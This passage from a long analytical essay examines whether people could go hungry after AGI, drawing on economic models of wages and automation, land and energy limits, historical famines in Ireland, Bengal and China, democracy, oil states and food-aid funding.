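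Wages would also fall less if land received a smaller share of income. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share at about 5%. With $c = 0.05$, the same expansion cuts wages by about 30% instead of half, though the amount of land a wage can rent still shrinks by a factor of a thousand.

The conclusion depends most on treating AI as labour. This assumption is reasonable because AGI, by definition, doesn't need people to run it or to do jobs it can't. Many people would call AI capital, since it runs on machines that somebody owns. If capital grew a thousandfold and labour stayed the same, wages in the equation would be about eight times higher, because each worker would have far more equipment. Machines have raised wages in roughly this way since the Industrial Revolution, but they needed people to run them or to do the jobs they couldn't.

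Barnett gives a 1-in-3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2-in-3 chance that they do within 100 years. The chances differ this much because he expects different forces to dominate at different times. Early on, AI systems might multiply faster than the railways and factories they work with. If labour grew tenfold and capital not at all, wages in the example would drop by 60%. But AI could also speed up construction and invention enough to keep wages up, and people might be slow to trust it to manage companies or governments. Barnett thinks invention must slow down in the long run, because even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity over 30,000 years by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Land and energy would still be scarce, so each additional AI worker would push wages down.

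In the past, starvation limited how far wages could fall. When pay fell below what people needed to live, some workers died, and the shortage of workers pushed pay back up. With AGI, employers could replace the workers who died with AI systems. Wages could then keep falling until they only just covered the energy an AI worker uses, which may be much less than a human needs.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

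The argument that even a superior competitor gains from trade rests on comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draw up 100 designs or pick 20 baskets of fruit, while a person can draw up one design or pick two baskets. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five designs for every basket it picks, while the person gives up only half a design. Both gain if they trade one design for one basket. The person can spend an hour picking fruit and end up with two designs instead of one, and the AI gets each basket for one design instead of five.

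However, the AI would need only six minutes to pick the two baskets she picks in an hour. If its owner can run another copy for $1 an hour in chips and electricity, nobody will pay her more than 10 cents for an hour's picking. She then earns at most $1 in a ten-hour day, so if food costs $2 a day, she starves. Comparative advantage guarantees that she gains something by trading, but, as Barnett points out, the gain can be too small to buy enough calories.

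She would earn much more if nobody could make more copies of the AI. The AI's owner would then give up five designs for each basket it picked, so the owner might pay her several designs for an hour's work. Her wage therefore depends on how scarce AI labour remains.

### When wages could hold up

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AGI can do all work but computing power is scarce. Computing power used to replace a worker can't be used for anything else, so a worker is worth the computing power she saves. Suppose replacing a nurse takes ten units of computing power, each of which could otherwise produce $3 worth of goods an hour. A hospital would then pay the nurse up to $30 an hour. The economy can grow enormously without her wage rising above $30, so labour's share of income falls towards zero even though her wage need not fall.

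Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. A cross-section of them could move to a zone without AI, work there as people used to, and produce at least what they used to earn. If wages outside were lower than that, somebody could profit by setting up such a zone, so in a competitive economy they can't stay below the old level.

The zone would need land, though. Restrepo says his argument fails if production also depends on finite resources other than computing power and human skill, because the zone would have to bid for them against AI companies. This happens in Barnett's model. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he says, the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that gain would go to landowners, including farmers who own their fields, so a landless labourer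 could still go hungry.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo's paper in *Discussion*, call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI companies could gain so much political power that workers would no longer be paid what they add to output.

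A higher total could also hide ruinous losses for some workers. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if computing power limits automation. But if software is the limit, companies automate a job as soon as somebody works out how, and wages for that skill can drop suddenly. For families with few savings, that could mean hunger even if average wages were rising.

Wages could rise a great deal if people and machines were imperfect substitutes. Take an economy whose output is

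$$Y = \left(\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{L}\right)^2$$

With one unit of labour and one of capital, output is 4 and labour earns 2. With 100 units of capital, output is 121 and labour earns 11. Labour's share of income has fallen from half to 9%, yet workers earn more than five times as much as before, even though machines could run this economy without workers. A collapse in labour's share therefore doesn't have to mean a collapse in wages, though the example doesn't show that real machines and people would remain complementary in this way.

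People might still earn money for food by providing services, because people like dealing with other people. In Patel's *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, an interview with two economists, Imas suggests that services would stay scarce if part of their value came from having a human involved. Patel wonders whether people serving other people could ever make up a big part of the economy. This work would have to make up a very big part for billions of workers to earn enough to eat.

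Physical work might also take longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to account for seeing, moving and handling things, which can take far more computing power than mathematics. If some essential physical jobs were costly enough to automate, people would keep doing them for a long time and labour would keep a meaningful share of income. Farm and care workers might then do better than accountants, but only until machines could do physical jobs cheaply too.

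### The speed of automation

A slow change would give the economy time to build the machines that keep human work valuable. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and assume that finished goods require every one of them. The tasks that only people can do are then a bottleneck, and people earn well by doing them. When companies automate a task, workers move into the remaining ones, where they compete and earn less, but human tasks become more valuable as companies build more machines for the tasks they have already automated. In their model, wages therefore depend on how fast companies automate new tasks compared with how fast they add machines.

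One can calculate how fast is too fast from their formulas and simulation values. The table assumes that some tasks always remain for people.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

The exact numbers depend on the simulated economy's very high rate of investment, so they aren't forecasts. But the simulation shows why workers could benefit from automation for years and then suddenly suffer when it sped up.

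If companies can automate every task, wages collapse no matter how much the economy invests. In a simulation where full automation takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves many tasks that are harder to automate, and wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. A family without savings or help would starve within weeks of such a collapse, even though an economist could reasonably call it a temporary disruption.

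It is harder to tell whether wages after a collapse would buy enough food. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital can do the same work as one unit of labour, so their result doesn't show how much it would cost to replace a real worker. If the machines that replaced a worker cost $40,000 a year to own and run, an employer would pay her up to $40,000 to do the job instead. If they cost $400, she would earn at most $400. Full automation would therefore push wages below subsistence only if the machines were cheap compared with food.

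Scarce resources make the outlook worse in this model, as they do in Barnett's. When Korinek and Suh add minerals or some other fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even if companies automate only a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Some tasks always remain for people in this scenario, but wages still fall after the peak because the scarce resource limits investment.

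The next few years would probably be much milder. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the period to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, the economy is growing by 15% a year, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%. Total wages would not have fallen as long as output had grown by at least a third. But nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed and receive no wages.

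### Could output itself fall?

The hope that food would become a trivial expense depends on AI making the world much richer. In a few models, AI makes the whole economy poorer instead.

In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, the economist Kotlikoff describes "Robots Are Us", a model he developed with Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs. In the model, people work when young, either as programmers or as priests, and live on their savings when old. When code becomes more durable, companies at first want more of it, and programmers earn more. But the old code keeps running, and eventually young programmers compete with programs whose authors have retired or died. Their wages fall, so they save less. The savings of the young fund the economy's machines and buildings, so the economy ends up with fewer of both and can end up producing less than if the code had never improved.

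This result requires the old to spend everything they have and leave nothing to the young. Kotlikoff thinks people are about that selfish. But a few very rich owners, or AI companies themselves, could reinvest their profits whatever happened to young people's wages, so capital would keep growing. Kotlikoff also expects output to settle at a lower level rather than disappear, except in extreme cases. If feeding everyone takes 5% of today's output, it would take 10% of an economy half the size, so society could afford the food even if many individuals couldn't.

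*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models companies that lay off their own customers. Suppose ten companies sell to one another's workers. Replacing a worker with AI saves a company $30 a day, but she then spends $35 a day less on the companies' products. The lost sales are split evenly among all ten, so the company that replaced her loses only $3.50 and comes out $26.50 ahead. Every company therefore replaces its workers, and together they lose $5 a day for each worker replaced. They can all foresee this, but a company that kept its workers while the others replaced theirs would do even worse.

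In symbols, if each replacement saves a company $s$ and reduces total spending by $\ell$, and there are $N$ companies, they automate whenever

$$s > \frac{\ell}{N}$$

although it is in their joint interest only when $s > \ell$. The trap requires competition, since a company with no rivals would bear the whole loss itself. It also requires that laid-off workers don't soon find other income.

In the basic version of this model, spending and profits fall, but companies make as much as before and sell it at lower prices. Cheaper food would help only people who still had some money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct the problem, and that a universal basic income would not, because companies would still automate too much. But they accept that a basic income would raise the minimum standard of living. That matters more for preventing hunger than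 whether companies automate the efficient amount.

Imas argues in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that weak demand would also shrink production only if most people lacked money and those who had it wanted to buy nothing more. Companies would then cut production and investment. A section heading in Patel's interview with Imas and Trammell calls such a collapse unlikely. That seems right for the economy as a whole, since rich people and AI companies could always want more data centres or spacecraft.

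Spending by the rich may not make up for lost food sales to the poor, because a billionaire can't eat thousands of times as much as a labourer. If poor customers could no longer pay, farmers might plant less even during an economic boom.

AI may be most likely to shrink an economy when it is only moderately useful. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model junior jobs as training for senior ones. If companies automate junior jobs with technology that is barely worth adopting, the economy loses some of its future experts and gains little in return, so output eventually falls. Sufficiently productive automation raises output and welfare. AGI would presumably be productive enough, so this is more of a danger before AGI than after it.

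Growth could also be disappointing. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, output would rise by only 20%, because those industries make up about a fifth of the American and British economies. It predicts little improvement in care, construction or hospitality. AGI in the sense used here could do those jobs too, so the argument works better as a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon. But if the argument is right, people in several large industries could lose their wages without society becoming rich enough to feed them easily.

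### When AI industry would need farmland

How soon land would become scarce depends on how fast AI-run industry grows. The industry's energy use roughly indicates how much land it would need, because if it ran on solar power, the panels would probably take up much more room than the computers and factories.

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). A solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and all weather. Supplying all of today's energy would therefore take 2 million square kilometres of solar farms, about the area of Mexico. Deserts and other barren land cover around 28 million square kilometres, so solar farms there could supply 14 times as much energy as the world uses now. Energy use would reach that level after almost four doublings. After six doublings, solar farms would need about 130 million square kilometres,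 which is nearly all the land that isn't under ice.

Serious conflict with farming would therefore begin between the fourth and sixth doubling of energy use. If energy use grew by 2% a year, four doublings would take about 140 years. If AI-run factories built more factories so quickly that energy use doubled every year, four doublings would take four years. Better panels, or panels at sea or in orbit, would delay the conflict. But with energy use doubling every year, even making room for eight times as much of it would delay the conflict by only three years.

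Nuclear power needs much less land, but nearly all the energy it releases ends up as heat. After six doublings, that heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which might warm the planet by around two degrees. After ten doublings, it would equal about a sixth of that sunlight, and crops would fail almost everywhere. So AI industry that avoided farmland could still destroy harvests if it kept growing on Earth.

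Today's data centres are far below these limits. One that uses a gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces, would need 100 square kilometres of solar panels. The panels for a thousand of them would take up about 0.6% of the world's cropland if they were all built on cropland. *From AI boom to economic bust* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has committed $105 billion to AI infrastructure in Ohio. Spending 1% of that on farmland at $20,000 a hectare would buy about 50,000 hectares, or roughly 1% of the state's farmland. This might affect local farmers who rent their fields, but it would hardly change the world price of wheat.

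Energy prices could affect food sooner than land prices do. The Korea Times article warns that data centres' growing demand for electricity could push up energy costs and keep inflation and interest rates high. If this prediction came true, farmers would pay more to pump water, store crops and borrow money. Fertiliser could also cost more, especially if power stations burned more of the natural gas that fertiliser factories use.

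Water is harder to move than food or electricity. A data centre that used up a district's groundwater could ruin the farms there and deprive farm labourers of their wages without affecting the world's food supply.

Keeping AI industry off farmland would limit its growth only slightly, even if it were growing very fast. Cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres, or an eighth of the ice-free land. If industry doubled every year and everyone agreed to keep it off cropland, it would run out of room only about ten weeks sooner than if it could build everywhere. But without such an agreement, companies might outbid wheat growers for land even while deserts stood empty, because farmland is often close to roads and power lines.

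## Do the powerful feed people they do not need?

People who could no longer pay for food would depend on whoever controlled it. Drago and Laine expect rulers to look after people only while those people are useful to them. If they are right, past famines should mostly have killed people the powerful did not need. The famines in Ireland in the 1840s and Bengal in 1943 fit this prediction fairly well. But the largest famine on record, in China, killed the people its government depended on most.

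### Ireland, 1845–52

Potato blight destroyed about a third of Ireland's potatoes in 1845, nearly all in 1846 and most again in 1848. Roughly three million poor people ate almost nothing else and could afford no substitute. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, in *Ireland's Great Famine*, estimates that about a million people, an eighth of the population, died. Most died of diseases such as typhus and dysentery. Some western counties lost a quarter of their people, while Wexford in the south-east lost hardly any.

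Popular accounts blame the Irish famine on merchants who kept exporting grain. Some historians, as summarised in History Ireland, reply that even all the exported food would not have replaced the lost potatoes, and that by 1847 Ireland was importing more grain than it exported. But Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, which could afford to import more. The United Kingdom's output per person was then over three times that of China in 1958, according to *The Next World and the New World* (Ó Gráda, 2018).

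The government in London first offered work on roads and other public projects. At their height these employed 700,000 people, but the wages were too low and malnourished men had to work outdoors through the winter. In 1847 soup kitchens replaced the works and fed three million people a day, and deaths seemed to fall. When food prices dropped that summer, the government decided that Ireland could manage on its own. It left the hungry to workhouses that Irish taxpayers had to fund. About a quarter of the famine's victims died in them. To qualify for relief, families who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the excess, which they might have farmed later. Ó Gráda also describes ministers who believed that God had sent the blight to cure overpopulation, and that too much kindness would weaken the lesson.

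The government and the landlords had little need of the people who died. Poor labourers couldn't vote and paid little tax. Landlords' rents fell by as much as a third during the famine, but afterwards tenants paid more promptly and prices rose for produce that takes a lot of land and little labour. These gains more than made up for any income they lost because there were fewer people.

The soup kitchens are harder to explain this way. The government needed those three million people no more in the spring of 1847 than it did that autumn, yet it fed them in the spring and stopped soon afterwards. So a government may feed millions of people it doesn't need, and it may also stop because the help begins to look expensive or morally unwise.

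### Bengal, 1943

Sen put the number of deaths in Bengal at about three million, twice the official inquiry's estimate. He calculated that the food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there had been no famine. But military spending had pushed up prices, and the price of rice nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943. Farm wages rose far less, so labourers could buy much less food with a day's pay. Some historians think rice was scarcer than Sen calculated, but a shortage would not explain why some groups starved and others ate normally.

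Britain ruled India and was at war with Japan, whose army had reached the border. The authorities removed boats from coastal Bengal so that the Japanese couldn't use them, which left fishermen without a livelihood and made rice harder to move. They also supplied subsidised food to workers in Calcutta's factories, railways and government offices. Villagers walked to the city and died on its pavements. The British government refused most requests for ships to bring grain because it wanted the ships for the war. Relief improved only after a new viceroy, Lord Wavell, visited Bengal in October and sent the army to distribute food.

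The Bengal famine of 1943 is the clearest case of rulers feeding the people they needed and neglecting the rest. The war effort depended on Calcutta's workers but not on farm labourers or fishermen, who died in the largest numbers. However, the British were also short of ships and afraid of losing the war. A ruler with abundant AI labour and no serious enemy would not have to choose between fighting a war and feeding people.

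### China, 1959–61

Estimates of the deaths in China range from 16.5 to 45 million. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that the average person needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 to allow for heavy work and healthy children. The lower threshold seems low for people who had to farm, and Chinese harvest statistics from those years are unreliable. But the average was well above even the higher threshold, so the food must have been very unevenly distributed.

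Meng and colleagues trace much of this to the way the state collected grain. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance, using past harvests, and couldn't easily change it when a harvest was poor. Suppose they expect a region to grow $E$ kilograms of grain per person and want to leave people $s$ kilograms each, so they set a quota of $E - s$. If the harvest falls short by a fraction $d$, each person keeps

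$$(1-d)E - (E-s) = s - dE$$

A larger $E$ therefore leaves people with less. Suppose the state plans to leave each person 200 kg, but harvests fall 20% short. People keep 120 kg in a region that expected 400 kg per person, and 150 kg in one that expected 250 kg. If a person needs 130 kg to survive, the more fertile region starves, even though two such regions of equal population would together have enough for everyone.

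The pattern of deaths fits this explanation. During the famine, but not in other years, death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person. Meng and colleagues estimate that the quota system accounts for 32–43% of the deaths. Historians attribute other deaths to ambitious provincial leaders who took too much grain, a policy of favouring the cities, and a commitment to export grain in exchange for industrial equipment.

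The Chinese government needed its peasants. About 80% of the population worked in agriculture, their grain fed the cities, and they were the Communist Party's main supporters. Letting them starve also damaged the next harvest, because the survivors were weak and had eaten some of the seed. Duvenaud's remark that life can only get so bad when you're needed therefore looks too optimistic.

The peasants lacked leverage. The state banned private stores of grain, closed the markets and stopped people from leaving. No newspaper or opposition party could report that the quotas were wrong. The government needed the peasantry as a whole but could manage without any particular village, and it hardly responded until the summer of 1960, when many of the victims had already died. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began importing more grain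 than it exported. Its dependence on the peasants probably helped to end the famine, but too late to save most of the victims.

Over 60% of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in economies without markets, where one authority controlled nearly all the food. A ruler who used AI to feed everyone from a central system would have similar control. His AI might detect a bad harvest much sooner than Chinese officials did, but people would have no other supplier if it made a mistake or he ignored its warnings.

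### Whether democracy prevents famine

Votes and newspapers might have given China's peasants the leverage they lacked. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Elected governments expect voters to punish them for a famine, and journalists make it hard to hide one. India had famines under British rule, the last in 1943, but after independence it got through a severe drought in 1973 without one.

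Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) objects that Sen can explain away counterexamples. He counts Zimbabwe in the early 1980s among his democratic successes, although the blog regards it as Mugabe's one-party state. He also excludes Ireland because it was under "alien rule". That exclusion is reasonable if people are protected by their own power to remove the government. Britain had a parliament and newspapers that reported the famine, but the people starving were not the voters who could punish ministers.

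In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, Plümper and Neumayer (2007) tested the claim on 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000. They found 35 famines and droughts with recorded deaths, nine in democracies. Democracies made up slightly less than a third of the sample, so these events were only a little rarer there. They killed an average of 43,000 people in democracies and 82,000 in autocracies. These averages depend on a few terrible years, and two-thirds of the 35 events killed fewer than 1,000 people. But democracies still had fewer deaths after Plümper and Neumayer controlled for income, civil war and population.

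Their explanation is that relief costs money, and a government may lose more support from the people who pay for it than it gains from the people it saves. In the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, the hungry could vote, but they were a minority and other people had to pay for their relief. The central government at first refused to accept how severe the food crisis was, and the state government would not declare a famine before an election. Most of the grain that eventually arrived came from the United States. The official figures are poor, but they imply between 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths.

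The World Peace Foundation reports a starker pattern among 22 famines in Africa since independence. Thirteen happened in countries without meaningful elections, eight where elections were unfree, and one in an electoral democracy, when Boko Haram's insurgency cut off north-eastern Nigeria in 2016. None happened in a liberal democracy, but few African countries have been liberal democracies for long. If liberal democracies accounted for 5% of the years studied across all countries, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the famines happened in one by luck alone. Seventeen of the 22 famines happened during wars.

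Democracy offers less protection against ordinary hunger than against famine. In an interview that the blogger Kituuka (2010) reposted, Sen said it would be "a misapprehension to believe that democracy solves the problem of hunger". Unlike famine, malnutrition that kills a few children in each village every year usually doesn't make headlines.

This evidence is good support for the view that leverage protects people from famine, but much weaker support for the view that people without leverage will starve. Plümper and Neumayer's data cover about 2,400 country-years (one country for one year) and include only twelve famines that killed more than 1,000 people. Even in autocracies, most years passed without famine deaths. But a risk of one in 200 each year would give a country about a 40% chance of at least one such famine in a century, and people who had lost their leverage for good would face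 that risk every year.

### Whose support a ruler needs

Autocrats also feed some of their people, and a theory in political science predicts which. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) calls the people with some say in choosing a leader the selectorate, and the people whose support the leader needs to stay in office the winning coalition. In a democracy the winning coalition may be half the voters, while a dictator's may be only some generals, police chiefs and relatives.

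A leader with a small coalition can buy its loyalty with cash, but cash doesn't stretch to millions of people. He then does better to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as clean water or protection from famine. If he has a budget $B$ and needs $W$ supporters, he can give each of them $B/W$ in cash. Suppose that spending the same budget on a public programme would be worth $v$ to each supporter. The programme is the better way to keep their support when

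$$v > \frac{B}{W}$$

A ruler with $1 billion to spend and 1,000 supporters could give each of them $1 million. No famine programme is worth that much to a supporter who already has enough to eat, such as a general. With 10 million supporters, the ruler could give each only $100, so spending the money on a famine programme worth $200 to each of them would win more support.

North Korea's famine in the 1990s fits the theory. Foreign donors sent food, but Plümper and Neumayer write that much of it went to officials and soldiers, while the government cut off whole regions it considered unimportant to its survival. Bihar fits less well, because a government with a large coalition can still neglect a minority whose support it doesn't need.

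AI could reduce $W$ to a handful of people, or to nobody if the ruler's machines defended and maintained themselves. Under the theory, he would then have no political reason to prevent famine, but he might have a lot of money left over to spend on whatever he cared about.

### States that live on oil and minerals

Oil states are the closest example of rulers who have money and little need for their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2001) found that countries relying on oil or mineral exports tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. He suggests this is partly because they tax people lightly, so citizens demand less of their governments.

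In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on resources. Countries with oil may have had other features that favoured dictatorship before anyone drilled. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s, and that oil did help autocrats from then on. This seems plausible, since oil can make a ruler less dependent on his citizens only if he receives the money. But the dispute is about democracy, and neither side's findings show that oil makes rulers let people starve.

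The governments of oil-rich Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give citizens free healthcare, secure public jobs and cheap electricity. Fewer than one child in a hundred there dies before the age of five. Equatorial Guinea also became rich from oil, and at the height of its boom its income per person was among the highest in Africa. But President Obiang, who took power in 1979, and his circle kept much of the money, and about seven children in a hundred still die before that age.

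The Gulf rulers may be more generous, but they also have more reason to be, because they share power with large families and tribes, and citizens staff much of the state. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic foods for more than a year. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending. Kuwait said its gift celebrated national anniversaries, but the timing suggests that fear of unrest played a part.

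Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and have almost no political influence. They eat because they work, and either government can send them home when they stop working. People whom no country needed would have no such place to go.

Equatorial Guinea is a better example of neglect. Foreign companies and a small workforce produce its oil, so President Obiang had little need for most of the population. His government spent little on clinics and clean water, and many children died who would have survived in Kuwait. But the oil boom did not cause a famine. People could still farm, fish, trade and buy imported food, and Obiang had no reason to stop them.

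Famines in resource-rich countries have come with war. South Sudan's government gets most of its revenue from oil, and the Los Angeles Times' *Famine is gripping two regions of war-torn Sudan* (2025) notes that the IPC confirmed famine there in 2017 and 2020, during and after a civil war. The Democratic Republic of Congo has enormous reserves of copper and cobalt, and tens of millions of its people face severe hunger. Its government has never fully controlled the mining regions in the east, where armed groups fight partly over the minerals. Congo is therefore better evidence of what happens when several groups compete for valuable resources than of what a secure ruler would do.

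### What feeding everyone would cost

Foreign donors offer another test of whether people help those they don't need. The amounts involved are small. The World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* (2026) puts the lowest cost of a healthy diet at an average of $4.28 per person per day in 2025, in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Raja (2026), in *UN*, reports that 2.69 billion people, or 32.7% of humanity, couldn't afford it, which implies a world population of about 8.2 billion. A healthy diet for everyone would therefore cost

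$$8.2 \text{ billion} \times \$4.28 \times 365 \approx \$12.8 \text{ trillion a year}$$

World output, measured in the same kind of dollars, is about $200 trillion, so this is roughly 6% of it, close to the 5% in the earlier calculations. Enough food to stay alive costs much less. UN agencies estimated in 2020 that a healthy diet cost almost five times as much as one that only supplied enough calories, mostly from a cheap staple such as rice or maize. Providing everyone with the calorie-only diet would cost a little over 1% of world output.

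For 2026, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food-aid agency, asked for $13 billion to help 110 million people in the most urgent need, or about $118 each. The WFP expected 318 million people to face crisis levels of hunger that year. Helping all of them at the same rate would have cost about $38 billion, roughly 0.03% of world output at market prices.

Donors gave far less than that. The WFP expected $6.4 billion for 2025, down from $10 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Greek news site Reporter.gr in *«Καμπανάκι» ΟΗΕ για επιδείνωση της κρίσης πείνας* (2025). The United States, the WFP's largest donor, had cut foreign aid sharply, and other governments were cutting theirs. Reuters' *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis* (2026) reports that donors had covered only half of the agency's 2026 appeal by late November. For 2027 the agency is asking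 for $12 billion to reach 91 million people, about a third of the 266 million it counts as facing acute hunger.

The cuts were worst where people were hungriest. The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East due to conflict* (2026) reports that funding for food and nutrition aid in the five places of greatest concern fell by 62% between 2022 and 2025. In Sudan, American money had helped to pay for neighbourhood kitchens. When it stopped, about 80% of the kitchens had to close, according to Zeteo's *Famine Conditions Spread in Sudan Amid World’s Worst Hunger Crisis* (2026). The money stopped because politics had changed in Washington, where people in Sudan had no vote, and not because donors had found the kitchens useless or the hungry less deserving.

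Money was only part of the problem in the most recent famines. In November 2025 the IPC confirmed famine in the Sudanese cities of El Fasher and Kadugli. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, had besieged El Fasher for about 18 months because it was the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. UN News' *Famine tightens grip on Sudan, with civilians trapped and aid blocked* (2025) describes families living on leaves, grass and animal feed. Zawya's *Famine conditions confirmed in Sudan's El Fasher and Kadugli* (2025) reports that hunger eased over the same months in parts of Sudan where the fighting had died down and traders and aid workers could return. The IPC also confirmed famine in northern Gaza in 2025, during Israel's campaign against Hamas, and hunger there eased after a ceasefire that October allowed more aid in.

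El Fasher's people starved because the city was useful to the besiegers' enemy, not because they were useless to the besiegers. An AI-equipped ruler without rivals would have less reason to besiege anyone, but several rulers fighting over territory would have as much reason as armies do now. According to The National, 13 areas of Sudan are still at risk of famine if the fighting intensifies and aid becomes harder to deliver.

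Foreign help has nevertheless prevented many deaths. Ó Gráda studied thirteen countries that had a serious food shortage, or widespread difficulty in getting food, in more than half the years since 2009. These crises almost never became famines, which he credits partly to international relief. Donors generally gained only a clearer conscience and perhaps some diplomatic goodwill from feeding these people.

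So powerful people do put slight weight on the lives of strangers, much as Greenblatt hopes AI systems would. They have given the WFP about one part in 18,000 of world output, which is often enough to prevent famine but leaves most of the acutely hungry without its help. If donors kept giving the same share, world output would have to grow about 240-fold before their gifts could buy basic calories for everyone, and over a thousandfold before they could buy everyone a healthy diet. Donors would probably give a larger share if billions of people had no other income. But the earlier calculation overestimated the money available for food, because it counted all development aid and most aid pays for other things.

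### Where the comparison with AI fails

Every ruler in these cases still needed some people. The British needed Calcutta's workers, and China's leaders needed their cities and the next harvest. Some of the victims starved partly because the government was saving food for people it needed more. A ruler whose machines did all the work would not have that reason to feed factory workers before fishermen.

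However, such a ruler would have less reason to correct a mistake. China's government changed course after hunger ruined its harvests and threatened its support in the countryside. If robots grew the ruler's food and guarded his palace, a famine in a distant province might not harm him.

Other countries have often saved people whose own government failed them, by sending food or taking them in. Bihar received American grain, and well over a million people left Ireland, though the poorest couldn't pay the fare. If people lost power in every country, nobody outside would be left to help, except perhaps an AI system or a rival ruler who happened to care.

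Future output could also be far larger. If food stayed cheap to produce, the extra output would remove a real obstacle to relief, since governments in Bihar and Ireland both worried about who would pay. But Britain could already afford to do much more for Ireland than it did. It spent less than £10 million on relief, and a few years later spent about £70 million on the Crimean War.

AI might also make it much easier to see where people are hungry and to send them food. That would probably have saved millions in China, where quotas set in advance took grain from villages that had none to spare. It would have helped less in Ireland, where ministers closed the soup kitchens even though newspapers had reported the famine.

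## Could people feed themselves without the AI-run economy?

People might still be able to feed themselves if nobody would employ or feed them. Farmers, bakers and plumbers traded with one another before AI, and in principle they could keep doing so after AI companies stopped wanting their work, so nobody would have to end up poorer than before AI. If this is right, indifference from the powerful would not be enough to starve anyone, because people would only need to be left alone.

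### The case for a separate economy

The zone without AI that Restrepo uses to put a floor under wages is a version of this argument. Whether it would prevent hunger depends on whether people in the zone could produce as much as they used to. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, which means a tenth of the workers with a tenth of everything else they use would make a tenth of the output. Farmers in the zone would therefore need their share of land, water and fuel. Thompson and colleagues point out that his results would hold only if AI could also replace inputs such as materials, space and energy.

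The zone would also need the right mix of people and equipment. A million web designers who moved to the countryside would have little to offer farmers in exchange for food. A cross-section of today's workers would include people who refine diesel and build tractors, but only a large population can support such industries. For example, a big fertiliser plant makes about a million tonnes of ammonia a year, enough for over 50 million people at today's average use. A separate economy with as many people as France might therefore manage, but a village would have to buy these products from outside or do without them.

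*Can Homo sapiens sustain an economy parallel to AI's*, an online discussion, raises the question of whether people would have to agree not to trade with the AI economy. For most goods they probably wouldn't. A baker with no money that AI companies accept can't buy flour from them, so he would get it from a farmer who wants bread. Land is different because a farmer might be able to sell her field to a data-centre company for far more than her neighbours could ever pay, and each sale would leave the neighbours less land to live on.

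One participant suggests the Old Order Amish as the closest precedent. They farm with horses and avoid much modern technology while living within a far richer society. But they need dollars to buy land on the open market and pay taxes, and they earn those dollars by selling to outsiders. High land prices have already pushed many of them out of farming and into carpentry or shopkeeping. The Amish are good evidence that a community can keep using old techniques among friendly neighbours, but weaker evidence that it could survive with nothing to sell them.

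### What farmers would need

About a quarter of the world's workers are in farming. The share is around 60% in low-income countries and around 3% in rich ones. So hundreds of millions of people already know how to grow food, but few of them live in the countries whose farms produce the most per worker.

Farms in rich countries use machines in place of people. In 1910, when horses pulled most American ploughs, over 13 million people worked on the country's farms, compared with fewer than 3 million now. Without tractors, the United States would need many millions of new farm workers, most of whom would have no farming experience.

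The world's farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, roughly 2.5% of all the oil people burn, according to figures in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). An AI-run economy could easily provide that much fuel for farm machinery. But farmers would also need refineries and spare parts, because a tractor with a broken fuel pump won't run.

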